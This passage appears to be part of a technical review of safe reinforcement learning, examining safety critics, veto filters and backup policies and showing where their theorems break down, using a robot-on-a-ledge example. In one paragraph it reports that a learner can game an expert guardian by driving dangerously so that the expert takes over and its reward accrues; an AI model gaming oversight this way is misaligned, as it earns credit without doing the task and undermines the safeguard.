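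The algorithm doesn't ensure that the starting claim is true. After 100 failed attempts, it executes the least risky action it has found, however high the estimated risk. This always happens when the last round's failure rate was above χ, because the threshold is then negative and no estimated probability can be below it. The lemma's premise therefore fails in every round that follows too many failures, which is when a guarantee would matter most.

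In the other rounds the threshold is still tiny, at most 0.0003 for χ = 0.03. With an exact critic, this threshold would be much stricter than χ. A robot that stays on the edge would pass only if $p$ were below about 0.000003, and it would then fall in at most about 0.15 percent of its 500-step crossings, well below the 3 percent limit set by χ.

A learned critic is unlikely to be accurate to the fourth decimal place. In the ledge example, the conservative penalty alone moved the estimates by 0.07, more than 200 times the threshold. If the policy changes by the same amount in every state, the penalties on later steps also add up and raise all estimates by almost 1, so no action would pass. The filter probably works mostly by picking the least risky of 100 candidates. That can be a good rule, but it depends on the critic ranking actions correctly, while the lemma is about the size of its estimates.

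The averaging step has a different problem, which is that the veto shapes the filtered policy while the lemma averages over the actions of the learner's own policy. Suppose the learner proposes stepping off the ledge half of the time and the veto blocks every attempt. The executed actions can then all have risk below the threshold while the learner's average risk is about one half, and the data from those executed actions can't rule this out.

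The same mismatch affects $\hat V_C$. The agent counts failures while the veto is active, so the count estimates the filtered policy's failure rate, but the theorem treats it as an estimate of the learner's. If the veto works well, the learner's rate could be much higher. Collecting more episodes wouldn't close this gap, and the term ζ doesn't account for it because ζ only covers random error.

The formula for ζ is also too favourable. Its error shrinks as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, but the error in an average of random outcomes normally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Kumar and colleagues use the latter rate, and it appears later in the safety paper's proof about total failures. At a true failure rate of 3 percent, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, more than half of χ. Reducing this to a tenth of χ takes about 3,200 episodes for each update.

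The constraint can also be justified without the veto, because the optimisation problem itself requires the new policy to satisfy it. Theorem 1 is formally about updates that solve this problem, but the algorithm only takes gradient steps, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier along the way. Achiam and colleagues point out that methods of this type guarantee the constraint only for the policy at convergence. Sometimes the problem also has no solution, because the current policy fails so often that no policy within the step limit is safe. Achiam and colleagues handle this case with a separate recovery update that only tries to reduce the cost.

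### The bound on total failures

Theorem 3 bounds total failures at order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|T}$ for a χ that shrinks over time. Its proof sums the per-update bound over all updates, with one episode after each update. The shrinking χ contributes a total that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The numbers of states and actions enter the bound through the sampling error, which the proof tracks separately for each state-action pair. This error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits to the pair.

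The proof fails at this step when states are continuous. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so its errors don't shrink because its visit counts don't grow.

Dividing the space into cells makes the number of states finite but huge. The four-legged robot in the experiments has 18 degrees of freedom, so ten cells for each give $10^{18}$ states, without counting speeds. Even without the theorem, we know that an agent fails at most once per episode. With 500-step episodes and a constant factor of 1, the formula gives a tighter bound only after $250{,}000\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ steps. A ledge with 100 positions and two actions would need 50 million steps, or 100,000 episodes. The four-legged robot would need more than $10^{23}$ steps.

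The proof also drops two terms. When it adds up the per-update bounds, the sum includes

$$-\sum_t\left(\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

and the next line leaves this out. That is valid if the overestimation margin cancels the last term, so the result rests on the same condition on Δ, which the statement of the theorem doesn't mention. If the margin falls short, every episode adds a fixed excess and the bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An excess of only 0.01 would add 100 failures over 10,000 episodes, compared with the 6 or so that the shrinking χ permits.

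### What the experiments found

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the algorithm in five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each. In two of them, a point-shaped agent or a car crosses a maze with traps and dies after spending 25 steps inside them. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block across a table and must avoid toppling it in one task and pushing it out of bounds in the other. In the last, a four-legged Laikago robot must walk as fast as possible without falling. Because this task is so hard, every method started from a controller that could already stand.

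The experiments compared the conservative critic with an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and Achiam and colleagues' algorithm. A fourth baseline had a safety critic that used the disagreement among 20 networks in place of the conservative penalty. The conservative critic had clearly fewer failures than all four, with similar or better rewards. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm and the 20-network critic also got close to zero failures per episode, but later in training than the conservative critic. A lower χ led to fewer failures and slower learning, as the theory predicts.

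In a further test on the car task, every method received 1,000 stored steps, each labeled by whether the car was in a trap. All methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic improved markedly.

These results support the algorithm as a whole, which combines a critic, a veto, a step limit and a Lagrange multiplier. They are weaker evidence for the conservative penalty itself. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and conservative safety critics on six other simulated tasks, using a different learning algorithm. The conservative critic had a higher average cost in four of the six. In a task where a cheetah has to stay below a speed limit, for example, its cost was 2.71, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary critic. The results varied so much between runs that none of these differences is conclusive, and the paper proposes a rival method.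 But the comparison doesn't show the consistent reduction in cost one would expect if overstating risk were the main source of safety.

Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates with the true costs in one navigation task. The conservative critic separated safe from unsafe areas better than the ordinary one. However, the error in its gradients, which the learner uses to find the direction in which the cost falls, was more than three times as large (1.95 compared with 0.58). They argue that raising all the estimates reduces the differences in estimated cost between actions.

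Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge several of the gaps between theorem and practice. They say the theory can't account precisely for the critic's early errors, which they see as the main cause of the failures at χ = 0. They accept that the limit of 100 attempts breaks the guarantee in the early stages, though they report that the guarantee held for most of training. They also expect the method to fail on difficult tasks without further assumptions, for instance when a robot is hard to keep stable. In the conference abstract, they write that the constraints "are satisfied with high probability", but in the full paper they write only that the constraints are "likely to be satisfied".

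### The bound as a guide to design

One defence of the theorem is that nobody uses this kind of bound for its numerical value. The same gap between theory and practice exists across the methods that limit the size of policy updates. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which made these methods popular, derives a penalty on policy change from a similar bound, but replaces it with a fixed limit on KL divergence because the penalty would make the steps very small in practice. Achiam and colleagues likewise describe an update with a full guarantee on costs, then propose a practical approximation because the guaranteed version takes steps that are too small. In their experiments, the approximation kept costs close to the limit.

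Later work confirms that the looseness comes from the mathematics, not the algorithms. According to *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021), the existing bounds break down as γ approaches 1, yet the algorithms perform best in that range. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) proves that the guarantee becomes trivial in the limit. Both papers derive bounds without this defect, but for rewards, not failures.

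The ledge example shows that a real update can have little effect. When the share of edge steps rises from 50 to 57 percent at $p$ = 0.001, the discounted failure probability rises from 0.047 to 0.053. Using the old policy's states in place of the new one's causes an error of about 0.00004, on the cautious side. The last term allows for an error of 0.09, which is over 2,000 times as large.

The theorem is mostly sensible as a practical guide. It supports taking small steps, counting failures over many episodes, and using a critic that errs towards caution, and the experiments with different values of χ fit this reading. It is less useful for choosing the conservatism weight, because it requires values in the thousands, which would stop the agent from acting, and the weights used in the experiments made hardly any difference.

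Accepting this defence also means giving up the claim to a guarantee. If real updates are safe because they are milder than the worst case, then the safety comes from the task, and someone has to show that the task is mild. We can do this on the ledge because we know $p$ and can calculate $\epsilon_C$. For a new robot, $\epsilon_C$ depends on the most dangerous state the robot could reach, which the critic is supposed to discover.

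Tangri and Calliess (2026) are more open about the problem. Their paper, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extends the same inequality from average costs to the probability that costs exceed a limit, and its bound contains the same factor, $\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Directly after the theorem, they note that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the step limit shrinks too, and that it leaves out any error in estimating costs and advantages. Their algorithm has fallback updates for when no policy within the step limit satisfies the constraints, and they state that none of its updates guarantees that the probability of exceeding the cost limit stays within the allowed level.

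## Critic error and the backup policy

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound stays near χ only if the critic overstates risk by more than is possible. Wagener and colleagues assume much less about the critic. In their algorithm, SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement), the critic can be exact or overstate risk, provided its estimates are consistent from one step to the next. However, their theorem requires a backup policy that is already safe from the start of the episode.

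### A one-sided condition

Written out, SAILR's relative veto lets a proposed action $a$ pass if

$$\hat Q_C(s,a)-\hat Q_C(s,\mu)\le\eta,$$

where $\hat Q_C(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate, $\hat Q_C(s,\mu)$ is its average over the actions of the backup policy μ in that state, and η is the intervention tolerance. The critic estimates the risk of taking one action and then following the backup policy for the rest of the episode. If the backup policy stays fixed, the correct answer doesn't change while the learner improves.

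Wagener and colleagues call the rule σ-admissible if the critic's values in safe states lie between 0 and γ and if, for every safe state and every action,

$$\hat Q_C(s,a)+\sigma\;\ge\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_C(s',\mu)\big],$$

where a failure has the value 1. The right-hand side is the critic's usual Bellman target. The critic slack σ covers the largest shortfall. An exact critic has σ = 0 because the two sides are equal, and a critic that exceeds its target also has σ = 0. Applying the inequality over and over shows that the backup policy's true risk is at most $\hat Q_C(s,a)+\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. So a critic with σ = 0 never understates that risk.

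A critic that never understates risk can still break the condition. Suppose that at one spot on the ledge the critic estimates a risk of 0.5 for both a wall step and a reckless step. That estimate is correct for the reckless step, but the wall step is perfectly safe. The difference between the two estimates is zero, so the reckless step passes the veto, and the robot falls about half the time it takes that step. The mistake shows up in the inequality one step earlier. The step that leads to this spot has an estimated risk of 0 but a target of 0.495, so σ must be at least 0.495.

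A critic that assigns a risk of 0.99 to everything meets the condition with σ = 0 when γ = 0.99. It vetoes nothing, because it rates all actions as equally risky. The theorem still holds because its bound starts from the critic's estimate of the backup policy's risk, which is 0.99.

### From single steps to a whole episode

To bound the filtered policy's risk, Wagener and colleagues use the performance-difference lemma, a more general form of the identity that Achiam and colleagues use for policy updates. The lemma takes any function of the state and gives the exact gap between that function at the start and a policy's value, as a sum of one-step differences. Here the function is $\hat Q_C(s,\mu)$. With $\pi_f$ for the filtered policy and $s_0$ for the start,

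$$V_C(\pi_f)-\hat Q_C(s_0,\mu)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_f}}\Big[c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_C(s',\mu)\big]-\hat Q_C(s,\mu)\Big].$$

Once the robot has failed, the bracket is zero. Before that, $c(s)$ is zero, and admissibility tells us that the middle term is at most $\hat Q_C(s,a)+\sigma$. The bracket is then at most

$$\sigma+\hat Q_C(s,a)-\hat Q_C(s,\mu).$$

The veto limits the rest. Any learner action that passes has a difference of at most η, and when the backup policy acts instead, the difference is zero on average. This gives their Theorem 2:

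$$V_C(\pi_f)\;\le\;\hat Q_C(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

(The paper also caps σ + η at 2γ, but at γ = 0.99 the cap only matters once the bound has reached 198.)

This bound has a factor of only $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the conservative critic's bound has $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The extra factor came from not knowing which states a new policy would visit. Admissibility covers every state, so it doesn't matter which ones the filtered policy visits. The bound also doesn't depend on the learner's own policy, so it holds even if the learner acts at random or tries to fall.

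Risk does build up this way on the ledge. If the backup policy keeps to the wall and the critic is exact, then at $p$ = 0.001 one edge step followed by a return to the wall has a risk of 0.00099, so a tolerance of η = 0.001 allows every edge step. A robot that proposes the edge at every step never triggers the veto, and its true discounted risk is about 0.09, close to the bound of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

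Most of the remaining gap comes from counting steps after a fall, when the bracket is zero. Leaving those steps out gives a tighter bound, which appears inside the paper's proof:

$$V_C(\pi_f)\;\le\;\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\hat Q_C(s_0,\mu)+\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma+\sigma+\eta}.$$

One line of the printed proof has $V_C(\pi_f)$ where $1-V_C(\pi_f)$ belongs, but the result is correct. For η = 0.001, the tighter bound is 0.0909. For η = 0.00099, the bound equals the robot's true risk of 0.0901, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

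### How accurate the critic has to be

At γ = 0.99, the bound adds 100(σ + η) to the estimated risk of the backup policy, so σ + η must be at most 0.0001 for the increase to stay within one percentage point.

Wagener and colleagues also work out what happens when a learned critic differs from an admissible one by up to $e$ in every state and for every action. The left side of the inequality may be $e$ too low, and the right side may be γ$e$ too high, so σ grows by at most (1+γ)$e$. The bound then grows by

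$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e=199\,e.$$

An error of half a percentage point adds 0.995 to the bound, which then rules out almost nothing. For the error to add at most one percentage point, $e$ must be at most 0.00005. At γ = 0.999, the multiplier is 1,999.

Errors this small can matter on the ledge. With η = 0, the veto should block every edge step. Suppose the critic estimates the risk of the wall step at 0.0005 when it is really 0, and the risk of the edge step at 0.00049 when it is really 0.00099. The edge then looks slightly safer than the wall, and the robot may stay on it for the whole crossing, which leads to a fall 39 percent of the time. Each error is one-twentieth of a percentage point, and the penalty in conservative training shifts ledge estimates by 140 times as much.

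As *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out, errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that estimates too low can produce an unsafe policy. In SAILR, an error that is the same for all actions doesn't affect the veto, but an error in the estimated gap between two actions does. If the critic halves every gap, the veto allows actions with twice the permitted extra risk.

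Planning ahead can reduce the slack. Each exact Bellman update, using the true dynamics and the least risky next action, multiplies σ by γ. At γ = 0.99, reducing σ to a tenth of its original value takes about 230 updates, and 16 updates leave 85 percent of it.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the same one-sided shortfall for an agent with a cost budget for each episode. Their filter compares the remaining budget with each action's predicted future cost, and lowers the probability of actions predicted to exceed it. They prove that the margin shrinks in one step by at most the critic's shortfall plus an error term for their learned model, but state that this doesn't certify the agent's safety over many steps. In tests on five tasks, the agent stayed within most budgets and mainly exceeded those close to zero,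 where even a small critic error can put the agent over budget. A small critic error can likewise break a designer's limit on failures when that limit is very low.

### Average error and the policy that seeks it out

Training minimises a critic's average squared error over the stored steps, not σ. Suppose a critic is exact on all but one in 10,000 stored steps, and on that one it predicts no risk when a fall is certain. Its root-mean-square error is only about 0.01, but σ is a maximum, so it is 0.99 and the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee.

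The theorem is stricter here than its proof requires. The expectation in the lemma covers only the states and actions that the filtered policy visits, so we could replace σ with the average slack along its path. If the robot reaches the bad spot in one episode out of a thousand, the mistake adds at most 0.001 to its risk. But this average depends on where the learner goes, and training steers it toward reward. If the shortcut runs through the bad spot, nothing in the critic's estimates discourages the robot from using it. After some training, the robot may go there in every episode, even though the critic hasn't changed.

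A veto also selects for actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If 1,000 actions each have a true risk of 0.1, the veto threshold is 0.05, and the critic's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, about six actions will pass, each rated at no more than half its true risk. An engineer who tests the critic on all 1,000 will find that it blocks more than 99 percent of them. But if the dangerous actions earn more reward than the safe ones, the learner will eventually choose among those six.

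Picking the action with the lowest estimated risk has a similar effect. If 100 actions all have a true risk of 0.05 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest estimate will be about 0.025 on average. The critic therefore underestimates the risk of the action the robot executes by about half, even though its estimates are right on average over the 100 actions.

### Evidence from recent cost critics

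*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests for this bias in Achiam and colleagues' algorithm and in a Lagrangian method. It compares the critics' estimates with true costs, measured by averaging over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates are consistently too low in every environment it reports.

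They attribute the bias to how these algorithms respond to violations. When a policy exceeds its limit, the next update favors actions with a low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only because of noise. Unsafe actions with high rewards then look acceptable, and the Bellman equation passes their low estimates back to earlier steps.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to store unsafe states that the agent has visited and add an extra cost in states that resemble them. This reduced violations. Replacing the extra cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant probably helps so little because it doesn't distinguish more dangerous states from less dangerous ones.

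The bias seems to be worst when costs are rare. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained agents on navigation tasks with few hazards. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the agents exceeded their cost limits. The paper mainly proposes a safer way to explore, and its theory assumes accurate cost estimates. For tasks with rare costs, however, it calls the underestimation "the major bottleneck", ahead of exploration.

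The same paper counts collisions and off-road driving during 512,000 steps of simulated driving, with one training run per method. At an intersection, the new method had 1,123 of these events, compared with 3,589 for a method that explores more optimistically. An older method with deliberately high cost estimates had 739, and it also had the fewest in the other two driving scenarios. This is some support for pessimistic critics, though the methods differ in other ways.

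Critics that learn only from stored data have a related problem. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that a search over all possible actions for the least hazardous one includes actions that never occur in the data, which leads the critic to understate the hazard. They restrict the search to actions like those in the data and use the higher of two critics' hazard estimates.

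Taking the higher estimate is a common precaution, and Kwon and colleagues do the same with a group of critics. This makes the critics less likely to understate risk, but it doesn't guarantee admissibility, because it can raise both sides of the inequality. With a relative veto, overstating the backup policy's risk is also dangerous, so in SAILR's neural-network version, Wagener and colleagues take the higher of two estimates for the proposed action and the lower of two for the backup policy.

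This evidence only partly applies to SAILR. Most of these critics evaluate a policy that keeps changing and is trained to lower their estimates. SAILR's critic can evaluate a fixed backup policy, so its Bellman target averages over that policy's actions and involves no search for a minimum. The learner can still exploit the critic's errors, but it doesn't feed them back into the critic's target in the same way. Gao and colleagues and Li, Kooij and Spaan both report that the bias of their corrected critics shrinks towards zero during training. That helps the final policy more than it helps a guarantee that has to hold from the first episode.

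### SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A point-shaped robot earns reward for following a circle of radius 5 quickly, but must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it can't complete the circle safely. Its backup policy brakes the robot to a stop. The other robot, a half-cheetah, earns reward for running fast and must keep one part of its body at a height between 0.4 and 1. Its main backup policy plans 16 steps ahead with a model of the robot. The tests used 10 random seeds for the point robot and 8 for the half-cheetah.

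The experiments compared SAILR with Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, a Lagrangian method, and the same Lagrangian method with a conservative critic as a filter. On the point robot, SAILR beat all three on reward, safety after training, and violations during training. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the baselines.

The theorem alone can't explain these results. The tolerance η was 0 for the point robot when the critic used a model, 0.08 when the critic used neural networks, and 0.2 for the half-cheetah's planner. With γ = 0.99, the last two values alone add 8 and 20 to the theorem's bound, which is uninformative above 1 because it bounds a probability. The tighter bound from the proof gives 0.89 and 0.95 for these values, even with an exact critic and a perfect backup policy.

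Much of the safety probably came from the cost signal. In the main experiments, the critic learned from a shaped cost, which rises gradually as the robot approaches the unsafe region, rather than from the plain failure label. Shaping raises the estimated risk near the boundary, and because the cost has no sudden jump, approximation errors do less damage. When Wagener and colleagues used the plain label on the point robot, only the version with an exact model was both safe in training and good at the task. They attribute the other versions' failures to a large σ. In another test, the critic's model gave the robot half its true mass. Violations kept mounting during training with the plain label, but shaping the cost prevented most of them.

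These comparisons keep the backup policy fixed and change only the critic, so they are good evidence that critic accuracy matters in practice. The neural-network version also had the unusual advantage of training on runs of the backup policy from 10 million state-action pairs, spread evenly over the whole space. Collecting these runs is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would have to start many of them right next to the boundary.

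SAILR also bounds the risk of running the learned policy without the filter after training. For the learner, each veto ends the episode with a penalty. If the penalty is 1, the bound is the earlier one plus the learner's shortfall from the best possible return in this modified task. With rewards between 0 and 1, that return can be as high as 100, so the learner must get within 0.01 of the optimum to add no more than one percentage point to the bound.

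The reduction also requires that at least one action passes the veto in every state. SAILR's relative rule ensures this. A simpler rule for the half-cheetah, which checked only the predicted height at the next step, probably didn't. Training with that rule produced no violations, but the learner's policy was consistently unsafe without the filter.

### What the backup policy has to guarantee

Theorem 2 guarantees that the filtered policy is at least as safe as the backup policy when the critic is exact and η = 0. Critic slack and tolerance can only raise the guaranteed bound on failure probability. If the backup policy's discounted failure probability is 20 percent from the initial state, the bound can't be lower than 20 percent, however good the critic is.

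The ledge has been an easy case because walking along the wall never causes a fall. If each step along the wall instead has a 0.0001 probability of causing a fall, the backup policy's discounted risk is about 0.01. That leaves 0.02 of the limit χ = 0.03 for the learner, so σ + η must stay below about 0.0002. Without discounting, the backup policy alone falls in 4.9 percent of 500-step crossings, which already exceeds the limit.

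The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state, though. Braking may be useless for a robot already moving at full speed next to the boundary, and the relative veto mostly stops blocking actions in such a state. The bound still holds because the robot must first reach that state, and each step can raise the backup policy's estimated risk by only a little on average.

An overly cautious backup policy reduces reward rather than safety. At γ = 0.99, SAILR's guarantee allows the learner's return to fall short of the best policy's by up to 200 times the (discounted) probability that the best policy would trigger a veto. If that probability is 0.1, the learner's return may be up to 20 lower than the best policy's, out of a maximum of 100.

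Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, rely on the backup policy even more. Their guardian has no safety critic. An expert driving policy takes over whenever its own probability of choosing the learner's action is below a confidence level $q$. Let $p_E$ be the highest probability, over all states, that the expert's next action is unsafe, and let $K$ be the size of the largest set of actions that the guardian permits in any state. Their bound is

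$$V_C(\pi_f)\le\frac{p_E}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac1q+\frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The bound includes $1/q$ because an action the expert often takes can't be very dangerous, or the expert would often fail. With γ = 0.99, $q$ = 0.5 and $K$ = 1, the bound is 10,200 times $p_E$. Keeping the bound at 1 percent requires an expert whose chance of making an unsafe choice is about one in a million in every state the car could be in. No expert can meet this requirement in a state where a crash is already unavoidable.

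Peng and colleagues also noticed that a learner can exploit a good guardian. It can drive dangerously so that the expert takes over, then collect the reward for the expert's driving without learning to drive. They limit this by penalising frequent interventions with a Lagrange multiplier. SAILR's learner has no such incentive because it receives no reward after a veto.

The strongest recent claims of safety during learning also rely on a backup policy. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm executes has zero constraint violation. This means that each policy's expected cost stays within the limit, which doesn't rule out falls. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and a learner that already knows a policy strictly below every limit, along with that policy's costs. The algorithm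 explores using cautious upper estimates of cost, and the gap between the known policy's cost and the limit gives it room to try something new. Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious policy for a similar reason.

| Result | What the backup policy must do | Where it must do so |
|---|---|---|
| Wagener and colleagues | Have a low discounted failure probability | From the start |
| Peng and colleagues | Almost never choose an unsafe action | In every state |
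| *RECREG* | Keep the undiscounted failure probability at or below χ | From every starting state |
| Li, Shu and colleagues | Keep every expected cost strictly below its limit | From the start |

Li, Shu and colleagues also show that a learner that knows the safe policy but not its costs can still avoid any violation by running the policy and estimating the costs cautiously. If it knows neither, it first has to search for a safe policy, and the guarantee changes from zero violation to a limit on total violation that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. For self-driving cars, they suggest a rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits. Someone has to write that controller and know that it is safe before the learner starts driving.

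## Enough data, including data on failures

A designer who has no safe controller can let the robot learn about danger beforehand, in a setting where a fall does little damage. Srinivasan and colleagues built their algorithm, SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), on this idea. Their theorem depends on coverage, which for a safety critic means that the earlier data must include actions that end in failure. A robot with a good filter rarely takes such actions.

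### A critic carried over to a new task

SQRL first pretrains the robot on an easier task. The learner's own policy collects data on reward, and the filtered policy collects a smaller set of recent episodes for the critic. In these episodes, the algorithm looks for actions whose estimated risk is just below the veto threshold, because they give the most information about where the boundary lies. In fine-tuning, the robot starts the real task with the pretrained policy and critic, and the filter stays on. The veto threshold, ε, is also the failure probability that the designer tolerates.

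Srinivasan and colleagues make four assumptions, which they say apply to their analysis and not to their experiments:

- The critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action that occurred in pretraining.
- An action that can lead to a failure state leads there with a probability above ε.
- The pretraining data cover all states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
- In every safe state there is a "safe" action, meaning one with a non-zero probability of leading to another safe state.

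Let $\Pi_\varepsilon$ be the set of policies that never take an action with a critic value of ε or more. Lemma 1 states that every policy in this set has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. If the critic is exact for the policy in question, there is almost nothing to prove:

$$V_C(\pi_f)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_f}\big[\hat Q_C(s,a)\big]<\varepsilon.$$

The equality is the assumption that the critic is exact, and the inequality holds simply because an average of numbers below ε is below ε. The lemma therefore adds very little to the first assumption.

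### New policies, old critic

By Theorem 1, every policy in fine-tuning belongs to $\Pi_\varepsilon$, because the filter discards any action that would put a policy outside this set. But the old critic defines the set, and its values describe the risk of an action when the *pretrained* policy acts afterwards, whereas a new policy may act quite differently.

The paper's default settings are γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1. Suppose an edge step on the ledge ends in a fall with probability 0.12, and the pretrained policy takes such a step once in a hundred steps. An exact critic then gives an edge step a value of about 0.086, which is below ε, so the veto allows it. If fine-tuning produces a policy that takes an edge step every time, its true discounted failure probability is 0.22, more than twice the limit, even though all four assumptions hold and the new policy belongs to $\Pi_\varepsilon$.

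The paper's proof misses this case because of the discount. According to the proof, a policy can exceed the limit only by taking an action that leads to failure with probability above ε, and an exact critic would have vetoed that action. But the critic weights a fall on the next step by γ, so it is certain to veto the action only if the failure probability is at least ε/γ, which is 0.143 at these settings.

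If we strengthen the second assumption to match, the argument works and proves more than the paper claims. The filter then blocks every action that could cause an immediate failure, whatever the policy does later, so the filtered policy never fails. Most of the safety comes from this assumption, which rules out rare failures such as a fall on one edge step in a thousand.

Re-evaluating the critic after each policy update wouldn't always close the gap. The paper defines the filtered policy using a critic that evaluates that same policy, and sometimes no policy and critic satisfy this definition. This happens in the example above if the learner almost always prefers the edge. If the filter allows edge steps, their risk is about 0.22, so the filter should block them. If it blocks them, a single edge step followed by the wall has a risk of 0.084, so the filter should allow it.

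The environment can also change. Srinivasan and colleagues allow the real task to have different dynamics from the pretraining task, and in one test they raise the friction of the robot's feet by 25 percent. Coverage doesn't help here because it concerns only which states and actions occur, not what follows from them. Suppose the critic learned on a dry ledge with $p$ = 0.0001, and rain then raises $p$ to 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the critic's risk estimate for a robot that stays on the edge is still about 0.01, which is below a threshold of 0.03. The true value is now 0.09, and the robot falls in 39 percent of its crossings instead of 4.9 percent, even though it has met no new state or action and Theorem 1 as stated is still true.

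### A "safe" action that fails half the time

The last assumption is too weak to support the guarantee. In an environment where every action, in every safe state, leads to failure half the time and to another safe state otherwise, every action counts as "safe" because its chance of reaching a safe state isn't zero. The other three assumptions can hold too. Yet the robot survives ten steps only about once in a thousand attempts, whatever its policy.

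With γ = 0.7, an exact critic gives every action in this environment a value of 0.54. The filter rejects all of them, so $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is empty and the theorem applies to no policies. The practical algorithm falls back on the least risky action, and the robot keeps failing on half of its steps.

The proof needs every state the robot can reach to have an action with a true risk below ε, and the learner has to propose such an action at least sometimes. Srinivasan and colleagues nearly say this at the end of their proof, where they write that the method works as long as the policy's possible actions include safe ones. This requirement is nearly as demanding as that of Peng and colleagues, who need an expert that is safe in every state, but here nobody supplies the expert.

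### What SQRL achieved

The experiments cover three simulated tasks. In the drunk spider task, where the agent must avoid lava, every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1 percent. In the second task, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4, and it fell around 5 percent of the time. In the third, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom learned to turn a cube by a quarter turn and then had to turn it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the learner without a critic did the task better.

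The comparison methods included Achiam and colleagues' algorithm and one that used the disagreement among ten critics. All of them went through the same two training phases as SQRL, so extra practice alone doesn't explain SQRL's advantage. Pretraining was long, at 500,000 steps for the walking robot and a million for the hand. SQRL shifts failures to pretraining, where they do little harm, and the low fall rates don't include them.

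The theorem can't explain the 5 percent, because it only limits discounted risk. At γ = 0.7, a robot with a steady fall probability of 4.7 percent per step would meet the limit of 0.1, but on average it would fall after about 21 steps of a 500-step episode.

The critic in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. Early in pretraining it overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore compute its training targets with the learner's unfiltered actions. Acting without the veto is usually riskier, so the resulting estimates probably overestimate the risk with the veto in place. The paper leaves the question of how to handle states and actions outside the training data to future work.

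### The filter removes its own training data

Coverage is hard to maintain because a critic learns about danger from failures, which a working filter prevents. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent training purely online "must fail a few times during training, and hence 0 failures is impossible".

But a few failures are not enough for an accurate estimate. A robot that takes 1,000 edge steps at $p$ = 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of seeing no fall. The data then cover the edge but contain no evidence of risk there. Estimating $p$ with a standard error of 10 percent of its value requires about 100 falls, or about 100,000 edge steps.

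Once a critic has learned to prevent failures, its new training data contains fewer of them. Thananjeyan and colleagues store up to a million steps in most of their tasks and update their critic on random batches of 1,000 steps. If each episode lasts 500 steps, a million steps hold about 2,000 episodes. If the robot falls in 5 percent of them, roughly one batch in ten contains a fall. If a better filter cuts the rate to 0.1 percent, only one batch in 500 does.

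*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes how the training data are likely to drift towards safe samples as the policy improves, and how the critic can then forget kinds of failure it once predicted. The robot might have to fall again for the critic to relearn them. The paper's remedy is to store unsafe samples separately and put a fixed share of them into every batch.

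Oversampling unsafe examples keeps old failures in the training data, but it changes what the critic's output means. Suppose one sample in a thousand is unsafe, but unsafe samples make up half of each training batch. Unless the algorithm corrects for the sampling, a well-fitted critic will assign a risk of 0.5 to a situation whose true risk is 0.001. The order of the risks stays the same, which may be enough for a filter in practice, but the theorems require the true probabilities.

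Data on old failures can also be misleading. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) calls the choice of data a dilemma. Collecting fresh data from the current policy is unsafe and takes considerable resources, while old data come from policies that may have little in common with the current one. The paper's compromise is to keep recent experience and discard the oldest first. This limits the amount of outdated data but loses older failures that a permanent store would keep.

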